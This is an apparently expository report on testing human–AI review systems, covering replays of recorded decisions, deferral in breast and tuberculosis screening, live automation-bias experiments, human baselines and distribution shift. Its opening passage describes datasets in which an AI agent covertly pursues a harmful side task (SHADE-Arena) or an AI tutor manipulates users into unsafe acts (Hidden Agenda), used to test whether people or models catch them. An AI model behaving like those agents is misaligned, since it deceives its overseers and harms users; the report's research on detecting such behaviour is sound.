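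On the deception transcripts, confidence was no better than chance even at finding the model's errors. This is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of computing or recalibrating confidence, and none scored above 0.523. Most of these methods need the model's separate responses, which the researchers had for only 30 of the 306 transcripts. But they had the model's overall confidence for all 306, and it scored only 0.509. Recalibration can't fix this because it rescales the confidence scores, and the order of those scores doesn't usefully separate right answers from wrong ones.

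The failure matters because people could have corrected the model on some of these transcripts. In the SHADE-Arena dataset, an AI agent sometimes carries out a harmful side task while doing ordinary office work. People and the model disagreed on 60% of the transcripts. Since people were right on 42.2% of them overall and the model on 57.8%, people alone were right on about a fifth. Yet the hybrids scored the same as the model.

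In another dataset, Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor tries to get a user to do something unsafe. People caught social manipulation that the model missed, such as coaxing out an email address, and the model caught suspicious links that people missed. Routing transcripts by kind of threat might therefore work better than routing them by confidence. But the researchers found this pattern after seeing who got which transcripts right, so it needs to be tested on new transcripts.

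The human answers may not have been fully independent, either. Participants could use the web and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively. Some may have repeated a language model's mistakes, which would mean they could correct fewer errors. Experts might also have done much better than lay raters on the science questions.

### When reviewers get help

Replaying an assisted system requires answers from people who had that assistance. Xu and colleagues collected such answers for 191 low-confidence questions, including the 122 in the test set. In one condition, 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy on the test questions rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

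Most of that improvement came from questions the model had already got right, where a combined system did not need human help. Human accuracy on those questions rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the model got wrong, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance, and participants still adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time.

In the other condition, the model split each question into smaller ones, answered those, asked people about the ones where its confidence was below 0.8, and assembled a final answer. This raised the majority score on the web-search questions from 45% to 55%, though there were only 20 of them. It scored zero on the 17 deception transcripts. The model had turned a conversation with a malicious gardening tutor into ten questions about things like weeds and keeping cats away, and none of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

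Hybrids built from the assisted answers scored 69.3% and 69.2% on the full test set, so neither form of help improved on the unassisted hybrid. (The paper's conclusion reports a gain of 0.2 points over the model for both, which is smaller than the gains in its results table.) On the low-confidence questions, all the hybrids were significantly better than the model in an analysis of individual answers, but an analysis of majority answers showed no significant differences. The majority result is safer because the individual analysis pairs each model answer with three people's answers, and those three comparisons are not independent tests of the model.

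### Replays of cancer screening

Breast screening suits this method because many programmes already have two people read every scan and keep both opinions. If the readers disagree, an arbitrator usually decides. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, used such records to build CoDoC, a program that either accepts a diagnostic AI's answer or defers to clinicians. Tuning it requires the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each case. CoDoC uses these to estimate how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, and it defers at scores where the clinicians do better.

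The deferral range is hard to estimate because cancers are so rare. The British data used to fit the rule included only 243 cancers in 12,169 cases, and many different cut-offs can fit so few cancers equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores before setting the range. The researchers chose the amount of smoothing using about 48,600 other cases, then evaluated the final system once on a test set of 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer.

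Double reading caught 67.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.1% of the women without cancer. One version of CoDoC caught 68.3% and cleared 96.9%, and deferring to double reading only when needed saved 1.4 human reads per woman. A version tuned to find more cancers caught 71.0% but cleared only 95.1%. Compared with double reading, it found about 14 more cancers and called back roughly 250 more healthy women. The 1-point drop in healthy women correctly cleared counted as non-inferior because the paper's margin allowed a drop of up to 5 points.

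Conditions were better for a hybrid here than in Xu and colleagues' replay, because the AI alone was slightly less accurate than double reading, not far more accurate than the people. But CoDoC also encountered AI scores that were useless for deciding when to defer. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it improved on three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule based on the AI's score could have helped significantly. Google DeepMind (2023) announced the work as a test in a "hypothetical medical setting", a description that fits any replay.

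*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger replay of 275,900 cases from Britain and Hungary, with scanners from four manufacturers. The AI replaced the second reader. If it agreed with the first reader, their shared answer was final. If it disagreed, the researchers used the arbitrator's recorded decision, or the original second reader's if there had been no arbitration.

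The share of cancers caught fell from 86.1% to 83.9% in Britain and from 88.8% to 87.5% in Hungary. Both drops were within the 10% relative loss the study allowed. The share of cases going to arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. For every 1,000 cases, double reading needs 2,000 readings and 33 arbitrations, while the AI system needs 1,000 readings and 123 arbitrations. The workload therefore falls by 44.8% if an arbitration takes as long as a reading, and by 30.0% if it takes four times as long.

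### Decisions that nobody recorded

The way Sharma and colleagues filled in missing arbitrations limits which decisions could change in their replay. When the AI flags a scan that both original readers passed, no arbitration took place, so the replay uses the second reader's decision and passes the scan again. The replayed decision can differ from the original only when the AI agrees with a first reader whom the original process overruled.

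This mattered most for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after one screening has missed them and before the next is due. The AI flagged 111 of the 373 interval cancers, but the replayed system caught only 27 of those 111. Sharma and colleagues therefore expect their figures to understate how many cancers the system would find in practice. However, the same rule also dismisses the AI's false alarms. In Britain the AI flagged about 10% of healthy women, compared with 3% to 5% for the first readers, yet the share of women called back stayed at 3.8%. If real arbitrators upheld some of those flags, more women would be called back.

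Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, instead simulated the missing arbitrations, giving the simulated arbitrator about the same accuracy as the real ones. This lets the AI's flags change the outcome. But the real arbitrators achieved that accuracy on scans where two human readers disagreed, and it may not hold for scans where both readers agreed and only the AI's result differed.

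Their replay of 249,402 Danish mammograms also showed that the effect of using AI depended on which reader it replaced. Replacing the first reader made no clear difference to the share of cancers caught, while replacing the second, who was usually more experienced, lowered it by about 1.6 percentage points. Letting the AI decide the clearest cases alone and leaving the rest to double reading raised the share by 1.3 points. The researchers chose the AI's cut-offs using the same mammograms they tested it on, which they acknowledge can overstate its accuracy.

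A replay can avoid the problem if the system only needs opinions that are on record. Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, restricted their 306,839 cases to those with every human opinion recorded. The AI replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first, and disagreements went to the original second reader. Workload fell by about 40%, and the system found about 0.1 fewer cancers per 1,000 cases. Because the AI could only remove second opinions, the replay can't measure how many extra cancers the AI might find if it could call for more review.

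### Simulated reviewers

Some studies replace people with simulated experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) tested an adaptive system on 100,000 news articles in four categories, with three simulated experts. At the start, each expert was always right on two categories and guessed at random on the other two, with 25% accuracy. In the hardest version, the experts' specialities and availability changed during the run. The system learned only whether the answer it chose was right. The experts were highly accurate on the articles the system sent them.

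Simulation can test whether a routing algorithm finds the right specialist and keeps up with changes, because the researchers know exactly what each expert is good at, which they rarely know about real reviewers. But the results don't show how much real reviewers would add. A simulated expert's random guess is as likely to be wrong on an easy article as on a hard one, while real reviewers tend to struggle with the same cases as the classifier, so simulation can make review look more useful than it is.

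The choice of comparison can also make a result seem stronger than it is. Dang and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret, the system's total loss minus that of the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight for the whole run. Under their assumptions, the average regret per case shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. But when experts change, even the best fixed strategy may perform poorly.

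Suppose two experts swap specialities halfway through, and the strategy's inputs don't include the date. Sending a category to the same expert throughout gives 100% accuracy in one half and 25% in the other, or 62.5% overall. If no fixed strategy does better, a system with 62.5% accuracy has no regret, even though one that detected the swap could get close to 100%. The fixed strategies in the proof are also limited to linear rules, which score each option by a weighted sum of the input features. Low regret therefore doesn't show that deferral beats a more powerful classifier used alone.

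### What the recorded reviewers didn't know

Recorded decisions include real human errors, but the reviewers made those decisions under different conditions than those the replay simulates. They didn't know a routing rule had picked the case for them, and their workload didn't change. In Sharma and colleagues' replay, arbitrators would have handled almost four times as many cases and settled disagreements between a colleague and a program instead of between two colleagues. The researchers state that they assume the arbitrators' decisions would stay the same.

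Measuring how reviewers react to these changes requires a live experiment, but a replay can at least reproduce the mix of cases. In Xu and colleagues' unassisted condition, each participant answered about 18 questions from the full range of difficulty, whereas reviewers in the hybrid would see mostly hard ones. An experimenter who already has a provisional routing rule can collect the human answers in batches that match the queue the rule would produce, at the planned pace of work.

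### When reviewers help to make the reference label

The most serious bias arises when the recorded reviewers also supplied the reference labels. Suppose the message service replays a sample with 100 harmful messages, 20 of which the routing rule sends to staff. Staff and classifier caught these numbers:

| Harmful messages | Total | Caught by staff | Caught by classifier | Caught by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
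| Routed to staff | 20 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Kept by the classifier | 80 | 66 | 72 | 60 |

The classifier alone catches 82 of the 100. The combined system catches 72 of the kept messages and 8 of the routed ones, 80 in total, so review makes the service slightly worse.

Now suppose the service treats the staff's recorded answers as the truth. Only the 74 messages that staff caught count as harmful. The classifier alone catches 64 of those, or 86%. The combined system catches 68, or 92%, because every staff decision is scored as correct. Review now appears to add 5 points. The 18 harmful messages that only the classifier caught also count as its false alarms.

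Screening data show a weaker form of this bias. A cancer counts as screen-detected only if the original readers called the woman back. In Sharma and colleagues' data, the first reader flagged 90.3% of screen-detected cancers and the AI 88.2%. When interval cancers are included, the first reader flagged 78.7% and the AI 80.1%. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which cancers are counted. The AI also raised more false alarms in Britain, so its higher detection rate in the second comparison doesn't make it the better reader.

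Labels can also bias the comparison against people. In two of Xu and colleagues' deception datasets, a transcript counted as deceptive only if the assistant had succeeded with an earlier participant, for example by getting the person to click a link. The test therefore left out attempts that those participants had resisted.

The best protection is still a separate panel of labellers, which doesn't have to label everything. The two systems in the example differ only on routed messages where staff and classifier disagree. Staff alone caught four of the ten harmful messages in this group, and the classifier alone caught the other six. Labelling all these disagreements, including those over harmless messages, is enough to show which system makes more correct decisions. To estimate the share of harmful messages each system catches, the panel would also have to label a random sample of the rest.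 *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* scores a combination of AI and human readers against an adjudicated reference standard, in which further review settles the label. Adjudication removes the bias only if the adjudicators are not the readers being tested.

Later outcomes can also help. Dvijotham and colleagues followed women for 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screening. Follow-up still leaves a gap, because women whom only the AI would have called back never had the tests that could have confirmed a cancer at the time. Elhakim and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study.

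If nobody can relabel the disputed cases, the experimenter can score them twice, first assuming the classifier was right on all of them and then assuming it was always wrong. If the same system scores higher both times, the doubtful labels don't affect the choice. If the result changes, the experimenter can't tell from the replay which system is better without reliable labels for those cases.

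## Experiments with reviewers working live

In a live experiment, researchers give people cases to review under different arrangements and record their decisions. Researchers who use a replay instead have to assume that reviewers would have answered the same way in the new system. Live experiments test that assumption, which often fails because reviewers react to the classifier's output, to the mix of cases in their queue and to being told that the classifier was unsure.

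### Telling reviewers that the classifier deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to decide whether each photograph contained an animal. On past labels, the classifier was right on 97.2% of images and individual volunteers on 96.1%. The researchers built a rule that sends people the images on which the classifier is least reliable, about 1% of the total.

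The researchers then recruited 198 people online, and each labelled 80 of these deferred images. Each participant saw 20 images with no message, 20 with a note that the classifier had deferred, 20 with the classifier's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers picked the images so that the classifier was right on exactly half.

Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with the deferral note alone. Both figures are far below the volunteers' 96.1% because these were the hard images. Bondi and colleagues think the note made people concentrate harder, but they didn't test this. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

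A medical experiment gave a less encouraging result. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes. An AI gave a separate prediction for each cause. One randomly chosen group saw every prediction. For the other group, the software withheld the predictions likely to mislead and showed a message in their place that the model deferred to the clinician.

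The results below cover only the predictions that the software would withhold, about 89% of which were wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy (%) | Needed treatments missed (%) | Unneeded treatments given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 31 | 40 |
| The AI's prediction | 50 | 41 | 55 |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55 | 42 | 41 |

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points through over-reliance, in which people follow a classifier's output when they would have done better without it. Deferral brought unneeded treatments back to normal but left misses 11 points higher than with no AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the deferral message to mean that the condition was absent, or focused more on the causes for which they did see a prediction. Participants in the wildlife experiment answered only one question per image, so neither problem could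 arise in quite the same way.

The rise in misses might partly be an effect of order. Every clinician did three cases without AI first, then six with it, so tiredness or haste could have raised misses in both groups by a similar amount. But misses under deferral rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 among those who had, though everyone worked in the same order. This counts against an order effect, but the researchers didn't test the difference for significance.

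The mix of cases also affects reviewers' accuracy. In the user study from *Too Much of the Same* (2026), participants were less accurate on whichever class made up most of their queue. An exploratory analysis suggests this happened because people with unbalanced queues were more likely to switch to a wrong answer after a long run of identical answers. A routing rule can therefore change reviewers' accuracy just by changing the proportion of harmful messages they see. This effect is separate from the problem of vigilance when targets are very rare.

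### A fact-checking experiment in two rounds

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used one live experiment to predict the results of another. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The classifier was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024, without web access. The researchers calibrated it by sorting statements into 200 bins by raw score and replacing each score with the share of true statements in its bin.

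In the first round, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the calibrated prediction. They were right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. These averages are nearly equal, but there were large differences between statements, which the researchers describe with a function, V(x).

**V(x) is the probability that a person decides correctly when shown a calibrated probability x that the statement is true.**

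The classifier's own accuracy at x is whichever is larger, x or 1 − x. If 24% of the statements at some score are true, calling them all false is right 76% of the time. These are some values from the first round:

| Probability shown, x | Classifier alone (%) | Person who sees x, V(x) (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76 | 73 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 62 |
| 0.57 | 57 | 64 |
| 0.65 | 65 | 67 |
| 0.81 | 81 | 79 |

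People improve accuracy a lot when the classifier is unsure and reduce it when the classifier is confident. Their accuracy crosses the classifier's at x = 0.33 and x = 0.69, so the best policy is to send people the statements between those values and let the classifier decide the rest. Learning to defer makes the same comparison, except that here the human accuracy comes from people who have seen the prediction.

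Unlike the clinicians, who followed wrong predictions too often, the fact-checkers ignored good ones. They could have matched the classifier on the confident cases by copying it, but they relied too much on their own judgement, and 29% of the statements they called certainly false were true. They also put in less effort when the classifier was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the prediction was 1 than when it was 0.5. In a later analysis, which was unplanned and needs extra assumptions, the researchers attributed most of the lost accuracy to overconfidence. They estimated that correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1.

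### Predicting policies that nobody has tried

V(x) can predict other arrangements if a reviewer's accuracy depends only on the probability on the screen, and not on how the system arrived at it. Suppose people see no predictions and know only that 65.4% of all statements are true. They are then in the same position as someone shown x = 0.654, so their accuracy should be V(0.654), or 67.3%. For a policy that automates some statements and tells people only the average probability of the rest, the prediction is:

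Accuracy = (share automated × classifier accuracy on those) + (share sent to people × V(average x of those))

A second round tested such predictions on 2,000 new people in September 2024. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) had registered the two-round design of *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* before the first round began. In August, once they had the first results, they registered an amendment that fixed the five policies and their cut-offs. Each participant judged eight statements under each policy, in random order.

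| Policy | Predicted accuracy (%) | Observed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, with no prediction | 67.3 | 68.9 |
| People decide everything and see the exact prediction | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded predictions | 73.2 | 72.5 |
| Fixed-threshold system, prediction hidden from people | 74.8 | 74.7 |
| Fixed-threshold system, prediction shown to people | 75.1 | 74.9 |

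The better fixed-threshold system beat GPT-4o alone by 1.6 points and people alone by 6, so it achieved complementarity. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the statements between GPT-4o and people. Showing people the prediction on their share added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. When people saw the prediction and decided every statement themselves, they were about a point less accurate than GPT-4o alone.

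These data also show how inaccurate a replay can be. For the policy with three rounded predictions, a replay using answers from people who saw no prediction would have estimated accuracy at 61% on the statements GPT-4o rated likely false and 74% on those it rated likely true. Measured accuracy in the experiment was 73% and 78%, and V(x) predicted 73% and 79%.

The method's forecasts missed by more than chance would usually produce (joint test, p = 0.01). People who saw no prediction did 1.6 points better than forecast, probably because the statements on which GPT-4o was confident were also somewhat easier for people. This violates the method's assumption, and the violation would be worse where reviewers and the classifier rely on the same evidence. People who saw the exact prediction did 1.2 points worse than in the first round, although their task was the same, possibly because the sessions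 were longer and included other policies. Agarwal and colleagues could detect this drift only because they repeated the first round's arrangement in the second. The method also needs calibrated predictions, so a service would have to recalibrate after a shift and check V(x) again.

The same function can be used to forecast results for better classifiers. With web access, GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. Given its scores and the 2024 participants' V(x), the best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. The gain over full automation would shrink from 2.3 points to 0.4. Nobody has run this experiment with people, and a gain of 0.4 points would be hard to verify with these reference labels. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found 12 where the label was wrong or ambiguous.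 If that proportion is typical, such labels affect about 8% of all statements.

### The average over many experiments

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. In the October 2026 run, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18).

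Only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, could be used for the second comparison, because the rest came from experiments that didn't measure the AI alone. Such experiments can show that AI helps people, but not that keeping people in the process helps. The fact-checking experiment had the same pattern when people made every decision. Seeing the classifier's prediction raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, but they were still less accurate than the classifier.

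The −0.35 probably overstates the loss a little. Vaccaro and colleagues used the higher-scoring party in each experiment as the baseline, and luck inflates the higher score. But if each score rests on 50 independent results, this adds at most about 0.08, too little to explain the finding. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the loss to −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

A larger problem is that about 94% of the variation in the second comparison reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so the average is a poor estimate for any one service. The analysis also combines decision tasks with creative ones and excludes experiments with simple predictive models or shallow classifiers, which many screening services use. An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a loss of 0.23.

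AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another developer re-checked 30 more. The model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks were small, and two language models can make the same mistake.

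In an exploratory analysis relevant to routing, combinations of people and AI did better relative to the stronger of the two alone when they divided the work. The researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so this result needs further testing, though the fact-checking experiment also suggests it.

### Assigning people and cases

Experimenters should randomly assign reviewers to arrangements and cases to reviewers. If the message service let staff volunteer to try the new screen, keen reviewers would probably sign up, and their skill would look like an effect of the screen.

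Each reviewer can work under every arrangement or under only one. Having each reviewer work under every arrangement cancels out differences in skill and gets more data from each person, but habits from one arrangement can carry over into the next. A good check for carryover is to repeat the comparison using only each person's decisions under the first arrangement they met. When Agarwal and colleagues did this, their data fell from 80,000 decisions to 16,000 and the standard errors roughly doubled, but the accuracies were broadly similar.

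Random order is essential when participants switch between arrangements, because the way they work changes over time. Participants who saw exact predictions took 57.8 seconds per statement when this was their first policy, but 44.6 seconds on average over all positions. If everyone had started with the same policy, the researchers might have mistaken the effect of practice for an effect of the policy. Participants also shouldn't judge the same case twice. A fault in the medical survey gave some clinicians a case first without AI and later with it, so Jabbour and colleagues had to repeat their analysis without the second answers, which didn't change the results.

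An hour-long experiment can't reveal slower changes in reviewers' behavior. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become careless, or the code may have improved. The finding still suggests that a service should run its experiment for weeks if it plans to rely on the result for years.

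### What reviewers know, earn and have time for

Although reviewers see what is on their own screens, experimenters can keep them from knowing what other groups see. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) put participants with and without an AI assistant in separate rooms and gave them websites that were identical apart from the assistant's recommendations and citations. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of software that matches patients to clinical trials, reviewers judged edited patient charts without knowing which program's reasoning had prompted the edits.

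Blinding matters even more for the people who supply the reference labels. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes reviewers who checked AI-generated product advertisements with the help of AI judges that flagged possible faults. The reviewers accepted 75% of the flags about products. When two people reviewed a set of advertisements with the flags hidden, their labels supported only 46%. If that rate held for all the product flags, reviewers wrongly accepted at least 29 of every 100. Using the reviewers' decisions as reference labels would have led to the conclusion that the judges were right 75% of the time. The blind labels were also uncertain, because one of the two people marked far fewer faults than the other.

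Pay should reward the decisions the service wants. The fact-checkers earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their stated probabilities. The wildlife participants got a flat £7, and the clinicians a $50 gift card. Flat pay gives people less reason to work hard on difficult cases. But paying per correct answer treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. If a miss harms the message service ten times as much as a false alarm, the bonus should weight the two errors accordingly.

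Time limits should match those of the real job. The message service's staff read 25 messages an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes, so an experiment that allowed ten minutes per message would probably make them look better than they are. Court staff typically take about four minutes per case, but the court experiment allowed ten to make up for its participants' inexperience. When time ran out, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. A rule like this can favour one group if the other is slower, so the report should give the number of unfinished cases in each group.

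The reviewers should also be the people who would do the work, or people with the same training. In another exploratory analysis, Jabbour and colleagues found that wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants but by 10 among physicians. An earlier study found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight but were not overconfident in their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues found the reverse among members of the public.

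### Scoring the classifier's right and wrong answers separately

An overall score can hide two large effects that nearly cancel out. In the wildlife experiment, showing the prediction without the deferral note raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the classifier got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it got wrong. Bondi and colleagues say the gain was smaller because people already tended to agree with the classifier when it was right, which left few answers for its prediction to change. With equal numbers of each kind of image, overall accuracy fell by about 1.8 points.

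With both figures, an experimenter can estimate the effect for a different mix of right and wrong predictions. Showing the prediction would have almost no net effect if the classifier were right on 63% of the routed images, because 0.63 × 5.1 is about equal to 0.37 × 8.7. The message service's classifier is right on 60% of its routed messages. If the same effects held there, showing the prediction would lower reviewers' scores by 0.4 points on ordinary data. If an attack cut the classifier's accuracy on routed messages to 40%, the drop would grow to 3.2 points. An experimenter could not predict that larger drop from a single overall score on ordinary data.

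### Reporting a human baseline

A human baseline is the score people get on the test without the classifier. A figure such as "people were 69% accurate" means little unless readers know who the people were and what conditions they worked under. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI models, and its three requirements for human baselines suit any comparison. A report should describe the sample and how the researchers recruited it, give the human scores and explain how the people's test differed from the AI's, and describe the conditions under which people worked. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

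The second round of the fact-checking experiment shows what this looks like in practice.

| Item | What Agarwal and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Sample and recruitment | 2,000 US adults from the online panel Prolific, recruited to match the population by sex, age and ethnicity, though older people were under-represented |
| Expertise and training | Members of the public, who answered comprehension questions and judged five practice statements |
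| Dropouts | 95.8% of those who began finished |
| Information and tools | The statement, the overall share of true statements, a search link and any outside source |
| Pay | 35 cents per correct answer and a $20 lottery |
| Difference from the classifier's test | People could search the web and GPT-4o could not |
| Score and uncertainty | 68.9%, with a standard error of 0.4 points that allows for repeated answers by the same person and about the same statement |

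The report should also state whether a score measures individual reviewers or a group vote. In Xu and colleagues' replay, majorities did better than individuals on the hardest questions. A service that assigns one reviewer to each message should use the individual score, and one that decides by a majority of three should measure majorities of three.

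## Experiments under distribution shift, and the test of adaptive systems

After a shift, a service has to re-estimate V(x), the accuracy of people who see a given probability. A fixed cut-off chosen on earlier data can also go out of date, because the incoming cases no longer resemble that data. How badly it then performs depends on whether the inputs, the share of harmful cases or the definition of harm has changed.

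### What each kind of shift does to a fixed cut-off

On an ordinary day, the invented message service receives 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful messages. Suppose its cut-offs divide them like this:

| Messages | Classifier passes | Staff review | Classifier removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 8,570 | 400 | 30 |
| Harmful | 70 | 100 | 830 |

Staff read 500 messages, and the classifier makes 100 errors on the 9,500 it decides.

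Now the share of harmful messages doubles to 20%, but each kind of message looks the same as before. Both rows keep their proportions, so the queue grows only slightly, to 556. The classifier's miss rate is unchanged, but its errors rise to about 167 because there are twice as many harmful messages to miss.

The scores also lose their calibration. The overall odds of harm have risen from 1:9 to 1:4, which multiplies the odds at every score by 2.25, so a message scored at 5% now has a 10.6% chance of being harmful. With the losses used earlier (10 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review), the best review band ran from 5% to 50%. If the scores are left uncorrected, the best band now runs from 2.3% to 31%. This is the easiest shift to repair, because the same factor corrects the odds at every score, as long as somebody knows the new share of harmful messages.

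A change in the inputs has no such general correction. Suppose the service opens in a second country, and 1,000 of its 10,000 daily messages now contain unfamiliar slang. If the classifier has low confidence on 450 of these and sends them to staff, and misclassifies 40 of the other 550, the queue grows to 900. But classifiers can also have high confidence on text they misclassify. If this one sends only 20 of the slang messages to staff and misclassifies 150 of the other 980, the queue shrinks to 470 while the errors more than double, so someone who watched only the queue would think the system had improved.

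When the service rewrites its rules, the messages and their scores stay the same. If the new rules ban a kind of message that arrives 200 times a day, and the classifier passes 190 of those and sends 10 to staff, the queue stays at 500 but the classifier now makes 290 errors. An alarm based only on scores cannot detect this, so the service needs new labels made under the new rules.

| Change | Review rate (%) | Error rate on messages the classifier decides (%) |
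|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Harmful share doubles | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| New slang, classifier often unsure | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| New slang, classifier mostly confident | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| New rules | 5.0 | 3.1 |

### People and classifiers on shifted cases

If a shift hurts classifiers more than it hurts people, human review should become more valuable. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this with live participants. In three separate tasks, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and what someone's profession was, based on a short online biography.

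The classifiers were linear models, which add up weighted features. The researchers trained them on defendants aged at least 25 (26 in the reoffending task) and on biographies of at least 281 characters, then used younger defendants and shorter biographies as shifted data. They balanced the classes in both test sets, so a change in the mix of right answers can't explain the results. Each task had 180 clean and 180 shifted cases and 1,296 crowdworkers, each of whom judged ten cases of each kind. These are the accuracies of the classifier and of the people who worked without help:

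| Task | People, clean (%) | Classifier, clean (%) | People, shifted (%) | Classifier, shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

The classifier's lead over people shrank or disappeared in every task. People lost about 5 points on younger defendants, while the classifier lost 13 points in one defendant task and 9 in the other. People did better on the shifted cases only in the biography task.

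Other participants got various forms of help, including explanations of the classifier's predictions. On clean data, they did worse than the classifier alone in every condition. On shifted data, the gap between people and the classifier narrowed significantly in 17 of 18 comparisons, including those with unaided groups. But no group did significantly better than the classifier, so none achieved complementarity, even where the classifier was barely better than chance.

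It is hard to generalise from the size of the narrowing, because Liu and colleagues chose their splits to make the classifier's accuracy drop as much as possible. They rejected splits by gender, for example, because the drop was too small. They also drew the test cases with five random seeds and kept the draw with the largest drop. In the pretrial task, a drop measured on 180 cases of each kind has a standard error of about 5 points. The largest of five independent draws would therefore overstate the drop by about 6 points on average, so chance could account for a good part of the 13 points reported.

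After the shift, people also agreed less often with the classifier's wrong predictions about defendants, but they didn't do so for biographies. Chiang and Yin, cited in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), found that people relied on a model more when the data had shifted and it was less accurate. It would be unsafe to assume that reviewers notice a shift and become more careful.

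People decided every case in these experiments, whereas Lai and colleagues tested a rule for routing cases. They asked 240 crowdworkers to act as moderators and write keyword rules for when to trust a model that detects toxic comments. Each participant searched the comments for a word, looked at the model's predictions for those comments, and added the word to a list if the predictions seemed sound. In use, the model could act only on comments that contained a listed word.

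When the model was trained on comments from the same community, adding the rules raised its precision (the share of flagged comments that were toxic). The model with rules did better than both the model alone and a plain keyword list with no model. When the model was trained on other data, the rules still improved it, but the plain keyword list did better than the model with rules. A study that compared only the model with and without rules would have found that human input helped in both cases, but would have missed that the moderators were better off using the keyword list without the model after the shift.

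The measure was also narrow, because the researchers assumed that nobody acts on comments outside the rules and didn't prioritise the share of all toxic comments caught. Fewer false alarms could therefore have come with more misses. But the researchers had reason to care about false alarms, because when they ran a version of their model on a Reddit community, the moderators asked them to shut it down for reporting too many harmless comments.

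The percentages from both experiments are out of date, since neither linear models nor crowdworkers from 2021 resemble a current service. An experimenter can still reuse the designs with current models and trained staff.

### Running the test in time order

One clean and one shifted test set may be enough to test a fixed system. Because an adaptive system changes during the test, its score depends on the order of the cases, so the experimenter has to run it on a stream of cases.

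A test might use eight weeks of messages, with the new slang appearing at the start of week five. Each system receives the messages in the order they arrived and decides each one before seeing its label. The experimenter scores the decision, then releases the label at the time the service would have had it. If appeals take a week to settle, their labels arrive a week late in the test too.

Shuffling the messages would hide any delay in handling the shift, because a model trained on a random half of the eight weeks would have seen the slang before its test on week five.

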